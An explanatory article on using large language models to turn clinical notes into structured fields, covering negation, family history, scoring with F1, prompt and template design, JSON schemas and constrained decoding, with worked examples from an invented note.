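# Large language models for structured clinical extraction: output formats, scoring and readiness for health records

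## What clinical extraction is and how a language model is asked to do it

Clinical extraction means turning the free text of a patient record into predefined fields, labels or codes. Doctors and nurses record much of what they learn about a patient as prose, in admission notes, progress notes, radiology reports and discharge letters. Software that counts cancer cases or issues bills needs the same facts in separate fields, such as one for a drug's name and another for its dose. For decades people have read the notes and typed in the facts. Hospitals and researchers now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to do this.

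Disease registries depend on this work. *Natural Language Processing for Cancer Surveillance*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes how cancer registrars read narrative records, pick out the reportable cases and enter them in standardized codes, which delays the appearance of diagnoses in the data. Billing also relies on codes. US hospitals report diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, and two federal agencies set the rules in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). The current set has 74,879 codes, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

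Researchers face the same problem when they look for patients to study. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) wanted yes-or-no answers to ten questions about patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The median clinic note was 1,788 words long, and someone had to read each note to find out, for instance, whether the patient had ever been in hospital for breathing trouble.

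### What a clinical note looks like

Here is an invented note, much shorter than a real one:

> Takes metoprolol 50 mg PO BD for HTN. Denies chest pain. Mother has T2DM.

A clinician reading this note easily understands that the patient takes 50 mg of metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug, by mouth (PO) twice a day (BD) for hypertension (HTN). The patient has no chest pain, and it is the patient's mother who has type 2 diabetes (T2DM). A program that only searched for medical problems would find hypertension, chest pain and diabetes, and would attribute all three to the patient, who has only hypertension.

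Toomath and Hibbert (2025), in *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, counted 1,668 uses of abbreviations in 200 letters from a hospital in Western Sydney, and all four abbreviations from the invented note were among the most common. The letters contained 350 different abbreviations, about half of which appeared only once, so a lookup list is unlikely to be complete. A list also would not settle which meaning is intended when an abbreviation has several. For example, "MS" can stand for morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis or mass spectrometry (*Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*).

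Notes also list many symptoms that the patient does not have, because clinicians write down what they asked about and did not find. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark built on hospital records, covers 3,943 recorded facts about 43 patients. Of these, 11.2% were negated, and 15.7% had some status other than "present", such as possible or historical. An automatic classifier assigned the statuses. It was reliable on negation but tended to mark facts as possible when physicians judged them to be present, so the 15.7% figure is probably slightly high.

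A relative's illness has to be recorded separately from the patient's own. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) labels "Her mother has breast cancer" as "associated with someone else". Dropping such mentions would lose useful information, since a mother's disease may be relevant to the patient's own risk. *Family History Extraction From Synthetic Clinical Narratives Using Natural Language Processing* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2019 competition devoted solely to extracting family history.

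Much of the text in health records is copied from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. Copied sentences go out of date as the patient's condition changes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) compared 173 intensive-care notes with drug records, scan reports and orders, and found at least one error in the copied text of 86% of them. One note still listed dobutamine, a heart drug, as being stopped after the team had restarted it. A single reviewer checked notes from one hospital unit, so the error rate may differ elsewhere. In any setting, though, a model can read an outdated sentence correctly and still return false information about the patient.

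Contradictions within a note are a milder form of the same problem. Chen and colleagues found notes with a worsening cough in the history section but "clinically stable" in the assessment, and their physicians disagreed more often on those cases.

### The main tasks

Extraction covers several tasks that differ considerably in difficulty. Many of them appear in *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or fixed collection of test questions with known answers, for comparing language models on real clinical text. The team ran 95 models on its 87 tasks, which come from 59 clinical text sources in nine languages.

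*Classification* assigns a label to a whole text. For example, a model should answer "yes" when asked whether the patient in the invented note has hypertension. There may be two possible labels or dozens, but the model never has to mark any passage in the note.

*Entity extraction*, which the research literature calls named entity recognition, means finding every mention of certain kinds of things and labeling each with its type. Given the invented note, a model should return metoprolol as a treatment, and hypertension, chest pain and type 2 diabetes as problems. This answer is correct for entity extraction even though it doesn't distinguish the patient's hypertension from the mother's diabetes.

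*Event extraction* adds the attributes. One BRIDGE task requires the model to extract each drug in a discharge summary with its dosage, route, frequency, duration and reason, and to record whether the drug appeared in a list or in running text. The model enters "not mentioned" for anything the summary omits. In the invented note, this would be the correct value for the duration of metoprolol. Another BRIDGE task is classified as entity extraction but also requires an attribute, since the model must mark each medical problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or not associated with the patient.

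*Coding* maps the text to a standard vocabulary, which requires knowledge of the code system as well as an understanding of the text. In ICD-10-CM, hypertension with no further detail becomes I10, and the mother's diabetes becomes Z83.3, family history of diabetes. E11.9 is also a valid code, but it would record type 2 diabetes in the patient, which the note does not support.

*Filling a case report form* combines much of the above. A case report form is the questionnaire that a clinical study completes for every patient. *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses 290 notes from an emergency department in Turin and a form with 134 items, each with its own closed list of allowed values. Some answers require interpretation. For example, a heart rate of 80 in a note must be recorded as "bradycardic", "normocardic" or "tachycardic". Clinicians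 found support for an average of 5.7 of the 134 items per note, and the correct value for the rest was "unknown".

### From trained encoders to prompted models

Before prompted models, researchers commonly used encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder converts text into numbers that a small added component can classify. To build a drug extractor, a team collected notes in which people had marked the drugs, then trained the model on them to label each word. Each new task required new training data, whereas a prompted model needs only a description of the task. Early prompted models were less accurate, however. In May 2024, Feng, Ronzano and colleagues still found in *Evaluation of large language model performance* that GPT-4 was well behind a specially trained encoder at picking entities out of research abstracts.

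The change from encoders to language models also made the output format harder to control. A language model can return text in any form, including a paragraph, whereas an encoder with a fixed set of labels can only return one of those labels, even when it chooses the wrong one.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At a temperature of zero, the model selects the most likely token each time, and Chen and colleagues got nearly identical answers over ten runs at that setting.

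A model trained only to continue text might respond to the invented note by writing more of it. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good responses to produce an *instruction-following model*. The text the user supplies is the *prompt*. For extraction, the prompt usually contains the instruction, the allowed values and the note, and a program sends it to the model and collects the reply. Kaczmarek and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for every item on their form, so each note took 134 calls to the model.

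*Zero-shot prompting* gives the model no worked examples, while *few-shot prompting* gives it a small number. For the invented note, an example might be the sentence "Father had a stroke" paired with the answer "stroke, not associated with patient". This shows the model how to handle relatives' conditions and how to format its reply. Wu and colleagues used five examples per task, drawn at random from outside the test set. Feng and colleagues used three, and found that examples similar in meaning to the input text helped more consistently than random ones.

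Zero-shot prompts can still take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues used zero-shot prompts that each included a list of rules, which a lung physician had revised over several rounds. The physician tested the rules on ten patients' notes, which the team kept separate from the hundred patients' notes used for scoring.

### Scoring one answer by hand

A model's answers are scored against *reference labels*, the answers people have decided are correct. For the lung study, three physicians answered every question separately and then met to agree on a single answer. Scored against the agreed answers, the physicians averaged 96.2%, which probably overstates their accuracy because they helped set those answers. Wu and colleagues used the labels that came with each source dataset and did not have clinicians recheck them. Reference labels are therefore good evidence of what a note says, but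 they contain some errors and judgement calls.

Suppose the reference labels for the invented note consist of four items, and a model returns three.

| Reference label | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| metoprolol, 50 mg, by mouth, twice daily, for hypertension | the same | right |
| hypertension: present | hypertension: present | right |
| chest pain: absent | nothing | missed |
| type 2 diabetes: not associated with patient | type 2 diabetes: present | wrong |

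The wrong answer is an easy one to produce. The model found the disease and lost track of whose it was.

*Precision* is the share of extracted items that are right. The model returned three items and two were right, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of true items that the model found, here two out of four, or 0.50. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.50 / (0.667 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

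The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by listing every possible item or by returning only the one most likely to be correct. Low precision and low recall also have different consequences. Chen and colleagues point out that in a study that recruits from extracted data, low precision lets in patients who do not qualify and low recall leaves out patients who do.

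The score depends on what counts as an item. Here every part had to match, so a model that misread BD as "once daily" would have received no credit for the metoprolol entry. If only the names had to match, the same answer's F1 would rise to 0.86. Precision would be 1, because all three names are in the reference, and recall would be 3/4. The whole difference between the two scores comes from the mother's diabetes, the error a doctor would care about most. Wu and colleagues compute both scores for extraction tasks and treat the stricter one, which includes attributes, as the main result.

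### Two questions inside one score

This scoring works only if the program can read the model's answer. A second model might reply to the invented note with an ordinary sentence, saying that the patient takes metoprolol 50 mg by mouth twice daily for hypertension and has no chest pain, and that the diabetes is the mother's. Every fact would be right, but the program would find no labelled fields and record an F1 of zero. The second model would then rank below the first, which scored 0.57 even though it wrongly attributed a disease to the patient and omitted a symptom.

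A single score combines whether the model read the note correctly and whether it gave the answer in the required form, so a low score does not show which went wrong. Both matter in practice, since a hospital database cannot store an answer written as a conversational sentence. A program can often fix the format afterwards, but a misread note has to be read again.

A model can also keep to the required format while reading the notes poorly, as the Turin experiment showed. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, used only the allowed values, but its accuracy was 0.920, lower than the 0.963 it would have scored by answering "unknown" to every item. It did better than that all-"unknown" baseline, 0.548 to 0.353, on an average that gives rare values the same weight as common ones, so it was extracting some information. But the breakdown that Kaczmarek and colleagues give implies that it got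 only about 43% of the informative items right, and that for each of those it filled in nearly four others where the clinicians had found nothing in the note to support a value.

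## Writing the instruction and the output template

Ambiguous instructions cause some extraction errors. If the instruction for the invented note is "list the medical problems", a model can follow it and either include or omit the mother's diabetes. The prompt writer has to specify whether to include relatives' conditions, resolve many similar ambiguities, and define an output format that a program can read.

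BRIDGE is a useful example because Wu and colleagues published their prompts. Each prompt identifies the input, such as a radiology report, and describes the task, where possible in the words of the dataset's creators. It then gives a fixed instruction, "Return your answer in the following format. DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION:", followed by the output template. For entity extraction, the template is usually "entity: ..., type: ...;", repeated for each entity. Banning explanations makes the answers easier for a program to read, though it may also affect accuracy.

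### Fields and permitted values

A field's definition should settle borderline cases. One BRIDGE task defines "dosage" as the amount of a drug in each administration, so the dosage in the invented note is 50 mg. Without that definition, 100 mg a day would be an equally reasonable answer.

Definitions can also overlap. A BRIDGE task on German notes about kidney patients has seven values for whether a finding is real. The prompt defines "speculated" as something that "is not present, but might occur in the future", and "possible_future" as something that "is not there, but might occur in the future". These definitions mean the same thing, so the prompt gives a model no basis for choosing between the two values.

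When a field has few possible answers, the prompt should list them. Otherwise "PO", "oral" and "by mouth" will all turn up in the route field, and a database will treat them as three different routes. The names of the values should also be clear. In a BRIDGE task on Chinese heart consultations, "patient-positive" means that the patient has a symptom, but for sleep, diet, smoking and drinking it means "normal". Anyone who saw "smoking: patient-positive" without the definitions would assume that the patient smokes. *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models* (2023), which tested models on clinical and biomedical tasks, reports that the researchers often had to adapt prompts to the model and task, or even replace the class names with more suitable ones.

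### Absent, negated, uncertain and conflicting information

An empty field can mean that the note doesn't mention the subject, that the note says the patient does not have the condition, or that the model skipped the field. BRIDGE's templates mark missing details in several ways, including "not mentioned", "None" and "[]". "None" is the riskiest of these, since "allergies: None" could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody wrote any down.

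Some templates have no code for missing information. In one BRIDGE task, the model reads a short description of why a patient came to an emergency department and labels whether the patient was having a gout flare. The original labels included "unknown", mostly for entries with no useful clinical content. Wu and colleagues removed "unknown", partly because models might misinterpret it, and kept only "Yes" and "No". That simplifies the benchmark, but a hospital will still receive such entries, and a model with only two options has to answer "Yes" or "No" even when the entry gives no basis for either.

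Negation and uncertainty belong in a status field with values such as "present", "absent" and "possible". The prompt should say which phrases count as possible, because readers differ over words like "likely" and "suspected". A separate field should record whose condition it is. The six-value BRIDGE scheme described earlier puts both facts in one field, so a mother's diabetes becomes "not associated with patient" whether it is confirmed or suspected.

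The instruction also needs a rule for contradictions. In a BRIDGE task on children's consultations, the model is instructed to judge each symptom's status from the whole dialogue rather than the current sentence, but not which statement to use if two disagree. Using the latest statement works when a doctor has changed a dose, but fails when someone has pasted in an old sentence later in the record. For contradictions like those in the lung study's notes, a value of "conflicting" is safer because a person can then review them.

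### Units, dates and several matches

BRIDGE's drug-dosage task uses the layout "drug: ..., dosage: ...;" and has no rule for units. That is enough for finding the dose in the text, but a program that compares doses needs the number and the unit in separate fields. It is usually safer to have the model copy both as written and let ordinary software convert them, since the model could make a mistake in the conversion.

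The date 03/04/2025 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain, so the prompt should state which order the notes use and which format to return. It should also allow incomplete dates. If a note says "diagnosed in 2019", the answer should be 2019, because 2019-01-01 would add a month and day that nobody recorded. The model can convert "two weeks ago" to a date only if the prompt includes the date of the note.

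When a text may have several correct answers, BRIDGE tells the model to assume there are N of them and to return "code 1, code 2, ..., code N". One such task assigns ICD-10 codes to Spanish radiology reports. Every report in that dataset has at least one code, so the template doesn't need an option for "none", but most hospital tasks would need one. The prompt should also specify how to handle repeats. If a note mentions metoprolol three times, a model could reasonably return one entry or three, and the choice affects both precision and recall.

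### Two BRIDGE templates in detail

A simple classification task gives the model a brain MRI report and has it decide whether the patient has had an acute ischemic stroke (AIS), in which a recent blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. The template is:

```
AIS: label
The optional list for "label" is ["Yes", "No"].
```

A program can read the answer by finding "AIS:" and taking the next word. The English is slightly off, since "optional list" presumably means "list of options", but the medical gaps matter more. The template has no value for a finding that a radiologist may describe as "possible small acute infarct", and no rule for a stroke that is several weeks old. The medical experts who labeled the reports had to put each one in one of two groups, so they must have settled such cases somehow, but the prompt does not include their rule. A model could therefore interpret a report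 correctly and still be marked wrong.

The event template for CHIP-CDEE, a set of Chinese disease histories and imaging reports, is much more detailed:

```
subject: ..., description: [..., ...], location: [..., ...], status: ...;
```

The subject is a disease or symptom, and the status is affirmed, negated or uncertain. The model writes "[]" if the text gives no description or location, and uses commas to separate several. The prompt also explains how to divide up a phrase. "Pain" is a subject on its own, while the Chinese word for chest tightness stays whole because that kind of tightness occurs only in the chest. By these rules, "Denies chest pain" would probably become:

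```
subject: pain, description: [], location: [chest], status: negated;
```

Few readers would arrive at that answer from the field names alone. Even so, the template leaves several things open:

- It has no field for the person, so the mother's diabetes would appear as an affirmed disease. This matters less for the texts in CHIP-CDEE, which mostly concern the patient's present illness, than it would for a full admission note.
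- The prompt mentions that a small share of subjects map to standard ICD terms, but not which ones. The model has to guess when to copy the text and when to replace it.
- There is no form for a text without findings.
- A description that contains a comma looks like two descriptions. JSON, a standard text format for structured data, avoids this by marking where each value begins and ends.

### How much the wording matters

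Two people can agree on all these choices and still phrase the prompt differently. *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such differences on clinical tasks. Doctors, nurses and other medical professionals wrote instructions after seeing a description of each task and a fictitious note. The team discarded poor and incomplete sets, then ran the remaining prompts, from 12 people for 16 tasks, on seven open models. These models are small by current standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

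For classification, the team used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The gap between the best and worst prompt for the same model and task reached 0.6, so the worst prompt scored at most 0.4, below guessing. For extraction, the gap reached 0.4 in F1. Chance probably widened these gaps, since they are the extremes and some tests had only 86 patients. Some results were much steadier. In identifying asthma, Mistral 7B averaged 0.974 over the twelve prompts with a standard deviation of 0.014, while Llama 2 7B averaged 0.696 with a standard deviation of 0.145.

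For the classification tasks, the team ignored the text the model wrote and compared the probabilities it gave to the allowed labels as its first token. Unreadable answers therefore cannot explain the gaps on those tasks; the wording changed which answer the model favored. The extraction scores are harder to interpret because the team parsed the written output and required exact matches, so format errors may account for part of the 0.4.

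Experienced users of language models did not reliably write better prompts than novices, and some novices consistently did better than experienced users. However, the people writing the prompts could not see the models' answers, and in practice people revise a prompt after seeing the output.

Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, compared types of prompt rather than phrasings. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 on five tasks. On coreference resolution, which means working out what an expression such as "the patient" refers to, GPT-3.5 scored 0.60 with a fill-in-the-blank prompt and 0.94 with either a set of rules or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. On the same task, Gemini did best with fill-in-the-blank (0.81) and worst with rules (0.67). When deciding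 whether a patient was taking a drug, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.72 and 0.76 with every type of prompt. Each of these tasks had only 105 annotated examples, so small differences mean little, but the range from 0.60 to 0.94 is too wide to be chance.

Research outside medicine has also found that models are sensitive to the wording of instructions. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that nearly identical instructions could produce very different scores from OpenAI's models at the time, and that the ranking of models changed with the wording. *POSIX* (2024) found that models trained to follow instructions were often more sensitive to rewording than the versions without that training. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes language models as extremely sensitive to small changes that preserve the meaning.

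The clinical figures come from models that are now old, and Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger commercial models. The effect of wording on the best models of late 2026 could be much smaller. A team can check by running several wordings on a set of labeled notes and comparing the scores. Sensitivity to wording also makes BRIDGE's rankings less certain, because they rest on one wording per task. Its three best zero-shot models scored 44.8, 44.2 and 44.2, and a different wording could easily reorder them.

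### What examples add

A definition explains what a field means, and an example also shows how much of the text the annotators marked for it. In the phrase "severe chest pain", an annotator might mark all three words or only "chest pain". Under exact matching, a model that chooses differently gets no credit, even though it identified the right symptom. A single worked example can show the model which words to include, how to punctuate them and how to handle repeats, including conventions that the prompt's author didn't think to state.

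In BRIDGE, adding five randomly chosen examples to the prompt raised the overall score for 91 of the 95 models. BRIDGE also reports each model's valid-output rate, the share of its answers that the scoring program could read. Comparing this rate with the overall score gives some idea of whether the gains came from more readable answers or more accurate ones.

| Model | Score, no examples | Score, five examples | Valid-output rate, no examples | Valid-output rate, five examples |
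|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 | 50.5 | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 14.2 | 33.1 | 56.1% | 95.7% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 21.3 | 15.5 | 88.3% | 66.9% |

OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, gained 18.9 points when given examples. Much of that may have come from learning the template, since almost half of its answers were unreadable without examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 11.7 points even though it already followed the template almost every time, so learning the template cannot explain much of its gain. The four models that got worse with examples were all reasoning models, which generate a reasoning trace before answering, and none had more than about 20 billion parameters. Two of them, including Phi-4-mini-reasoning, also broke the template much more often.

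Gemini most likely improved because the examples showed the annotators' conventions. Examples substantially improved entity and event extraction, where conventions about boundaries and attributes matter most. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that complex tasks need examples to clarify definitions and criteria. But they did not test this directly, and the examples could have helped in other ways, such as by showing which labels are common. Examples do not always help. Sivarajkumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 0.82 at interpreting abbreviations with two examples and 0.96 with rules, perhaps because an explanation of one abbreviation is little help in interpreting another.

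An experiment could separate format from conventions by giving the same models the same notes with four different prompts:

1. the instruction and template alone;
2. the same, with five examples in the right layout but on an unrelated subject, such as ingredients in recipes;
3. the same as the first, with the annotators' full written guidelines;
4. the same as the first, with five real clinical examples.

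Examples built from recipes can teach the layout but not the clinical conventions. Format would be the main cause if they produced most of the gain, and conventions would be if the guidelines did. A further test would relabel the clinical examples under a different convention, such as including the dose in the drug's name. A model that learns conventions from examples should then include the dose too, and its score against the original labels should fall. Each condition would need many sets of examples, not the single set of five that BRIDGE used for each dataset. Using software to force every answer into the template would rule out unreadable output as an explanation.

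### A weak prompt and a better one

Here is a weak prompt for the invented note:

```
Extract the medications and conditions from this note.
Format: name: ..., details: ...;
```

And here is an improved version:

```
List every drug and every medical problem in the note below.
Include problems the note rules out and problems of relatives.

Write one line per item, in one of these layouts:
drug | name | dose | unit | route | times per day | reason
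problem | name | status | person

name, reason: write abbreviations out in full
dose, unit: the amount taken each time, as written in the note
route: oral, intravenous, inhaled or other
times per day: a number; for other schedules, copy the note
status: present, absent or possible
        (possible includes "probable", "suspected" and "?")
person: patient, or the relative the note names

If the note does not give a detail, write: not stated
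If the note contradicts itself on a detail, write: conflicting
If an item appears more than once, list it once.
If the note has no drugs or problems, write: none

Example note: Started trimethoprim 200 mg for ?UTI. Father has asthma.
Example answer:
drug | trimethoprim | 200 | mg | not stated | not stated | urinary tract infection
problem | urinary tract infection | possible | patient
problem | asthma | present | father
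```

The correct answer for the invented note would be:

```
drug | metoprolol | 50 | mg | oral | 2 | hypertension
problem | hypertension | present | patient
problem | chest pain | absent | patient
problem | type 2 diabetes | present | mother
```

The opening lines address the earlier scoring example's mistakes about the chest pain and the mother's diabetes. The word "conditions" in the weak prompt could be read as excluding both. Separate fields for status and person let the model record that the diabetes is real and that it is the mother's.

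"Details" in the weak prompt could hold anything in any order, so the new version gives each part of the prescription its own place. Defining the dose as the amount taken each time rules out 100 mg, and writing the frequency as a number gives "BD" and "twice daily" the same value. The vertical bars prevent confusion when a reason contains a comma.

"Not stated" gives the model an alternative to guessing. The example uses it for the route of trimethoprim, which the note does not give. A model might otherwise fill in "oral" because people normally take the drug by mouth. This note does not need "conflicting" or "none", but a prompt that will run on thousands of notes does. Without the rule about repeats, hypertension could appear twice if the note mentioned it again.

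The instruction asks for abbreviations to be written out in full because the reference labels used earlier have "hypertension" rather than "HTN". A team whose annotators copied the note's own words would need to have the model keep abbreviations as written. The example covers an uncertain diagnosis, a relative's illness and missing details in two short sentences. It shares no drug or disease with the invented note, so the model cannot get the answer by copying the example.

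## Making the model keep to the template

A prompt can describe a template, but the model may still depart from it. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed BRIDGE's templates 99.4% of the time without examples, would produce about 600 unreadable answers in 100,000 at that rate. There are four common ways to get output that a program can read:

- *Prompting alone*: the prompt describes the template and nothing enforces it.
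- *Parsing and retrying*: a program checks each answer, cleans up what it can, and calls the model again if it still can't read the result.
- *A provider's output mode*: the company that runs the model offers a setting for JSON output, or for JSON that matches a particular schema.
- *Constrained decoding*: software blocks every token that would break the format while the model is writing.

The last two overlap, because providers can use constrained decoding to implement their output modes.

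### What goes wrong with prompting alone

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) measured how often small models produce readable output from clinical notes in three formats. The dose in the invented note would be `{"dose": "50 mg"}` in JSON, `<dose>50 mg</dose>` in XML and `dose: 50 mg` in YAML.

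The team ran seven open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on just over a hundred hospital notes. An "open" prompt asked for all the data in the note and left the model to invent the field names. "Targeted" prompts asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics. An answer counted as readable if a standard parser, the program that splits formatted text into fields, accepted it. The team's software could remove a code fence first (a pair of markers that chatbots often put around code), but nobody corrected answers by hand. Here are the results for three of the models:

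| Model | JSON, open | JSON, targeted | XML, open | XML, targeted | YAML, open | YAML, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 94.4% | 41.1% | 81.6% | 29.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% | 97.8% | 54.2% | 96.9% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.7% | 98.4% | 44.9% | 97.8% |

JSON had the highest rate for all seven models with both kinds of prompt. Larger models did better overall. The 14-billion-parameter models averaged 90.3%, the 8-billion ones 82.6% and the smallest 80.9%. But the type of prompt mattered more than size. With a targeted prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Llama produced readable JSON more often than the 8-billion one did with an open prompt.

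Longer notes failed more often, though the correlation was weak (−0.08). At equal length, discharge summaries were easier to convert than nursing notes, and physicians' notes were harder. Neveditsin and colleagues attribute this to the regular headings in discharge summaries and the dense strings of numbers, units and symbols in physicians' notes.

Those strings caused many of the errors. JSON allows a plain number without quotation marks, but not a blood pressure of 128/68 or a value like 300mg. Models wrote both without quotation marks, which made the whole answer unreadable. They also left out commas between fields and put quotation marks inside text without the backslash that JSON requires (an *unescaped character*). In XML, a field name cannot begin with a digit, so "24_hour_events" broke the file. YAML uses colons to separate names from values, and sentences copied from the notes often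 contained colons too.

Some models also got stuck repeating themselves, in one case writing "Hepatic dysfunction" over and over. This happened in 31 JSON answers, 78 XML answers and 109 YAML answers.

The study tested only whether a parser could read the answers, not whether they were right. It also used small models, so its rates are weak evidence of how the best current models perform. But a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers may well use a small model.

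### Parsing and retrying

The simplest repair is to find the first opening brace in the answer, find the closing brace that matches it, and discard everything else. This removes code fences and sentences such as "Here is the JSON you asked for". Adding quotation marks around 128/68 is also fairly safe, but filling in a missing value is not, because the program would be adding made-up clinical information.

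If the repair fails, the program calls the model again. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction*, a study of scan reports, allowed five attempts, then recorded a null (an empty value) and counted it as incorrect. That rule is reasonable for scoring, but a live database needs separate codes for failed calls and missing information.

Retrying helps most when failures are random. At a temperature of zero, a second call with the same prompt will usually return the same broken answer, so the program has to change the call, for example by adding the parser's error message to the prompt. Retrying also doesn't help with answers that are readable but wrong, because the parser accepts them and the program never makes a second call. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) makes this point about small models.

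### JSON modes and schemas

A schema tells the software what a readable answer must contain. This one, written in JSON Schema, describes a single medical problem:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name":   {"type": "string"},
    "status": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["present", "absent", "possible"]},
    "person": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["name", "status", "person"],
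  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The name and person can be any text, but the status must be one of the three values after "enum". All three fields must appear, and the last line forbids any other fields.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide describes two modes. The older JSON mode ensures valid JSON but ignores the schema, so it would allow `{"diagnosis": "high blood pressure"}` even though the field name is wrong and the status is missing. The newer mode, Structured Outputs, also enforces the schema, and OpenAI recommends it for any model that supports it.

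*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared similar options on about a hundred non-clinical tasks, each with its own schema. For every model tested, enforcing the schema worked significantly better than enforcing only the rules of JSON, which worked better than enforcing nothing.

Providers enforce only part of JSON Schema, and the supported part varies by provider. OpenAI can enforce a minimum and maximum for a number, which would stop a model from returning a heart rate of 800. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide lists numerical limits as unsupported. Most of the company's software libraries move the limit into the field's description, where the model can read it, and some also check the answer afterwards.

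Providers also limit the size of a schema. OpenAI requires every field to be present and suggests allowing null for information that may be missing. Anthropic accepts at most 16 fields that can hold more than one type of value, such as "text or null". The Turin case report form has 134 items, so a schema that allowed null for each would far exceed Anthropic's limit. Adding "unknown" to each item's list of values avoids that limit, because "unknown" is text like the other values, but a form this large could still exceed Anthropic's limits on overall complexity.

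Anthropic stores schemas for up to 24 hours without the protections it gives to prompts and answers, and tells customers to keep patient information out of schemas. So a hospital should not build a separate schema for each patient that lists the patient's drugs as the permitted values.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding changes the step at which the model selects its next token. The developer first supplies the format as a schema or a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure:

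1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A separate program checks which tokens could legally come next, given the text so far. It marks those with 1 and all others with 0.
3. The software sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero.
4. It selects the next token from those that remain, adds it to the text and starts again.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the rule as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

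q(v) = p(v) × m(v) / Z

Here p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, and m(v) is 1 if the format permits the token and 0 if it does not. Z, the sum of p(v) × m(v) over the whole vocabulary, is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities, q(v), add up to 1.

Suppose a model is filling in the status field of the schema above for the phrase "Denies chest pain". Without constraints, it might write "negated", which interprets the note correctly but is not on the schema's list. Constraints prevent it from starting that word, and the most likely of the remaining words is probably "absent", the right label.

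The method needs no retraining, but it requires control over how the model selects tokens. A hospital that runs an open model has that control, while one that uses a commercial model over the internet is usually limited to the controls the provider offers.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which applies constrained decoding to generated programs, notes that the technique does not ensure that the output is correct or that the model ever finishes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) explains one reason the model may not finish. The usual check tests whether the text so far could be completed at some length, not whether it could be completed within the remaining tokens. A model can therefore obey the grammar at every step and still run out of tokens before the closing brace.

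### When the schema leaves out the right answer

Blocking tokens can also turn a good answer into a bad one. Suppose a form asks whether the patient has ever smoked, and the note doesn't mention smoking. The model gives "not documented" a probability of 0.70, "yes" 0.20 and "no" 0.10. (For simplicity, each answer is one token.)

If the schema permits only "yes" and "no", the software sets the 0.70 to zero. The permitted answers have a total probability of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so "yes" becomes 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 and "no" becomes 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33.

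| Answer | Model's own probability | Only "yes" and "no" permitted | All three permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| not documented | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| yes | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

At a temperature of zero, the model will now answer "yes". The output is valid, but the database will record a history of smoking that nobody documented. The new probability is also misleading. Anyone who used 0.67 as a measure of confidence would think the model favored "yes", when it originally gave that answer a probability of only 0.20.

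Adding "not documented" to the permitted values solves the problem in this example. Nothing is blocked, so Z is 1 and the probabilities don't change. At a temperature of zero, the model answers "not documented". If the software sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model would still answer "yes" or "no" 30% of the time, which is a good reason to keep the temperature low.

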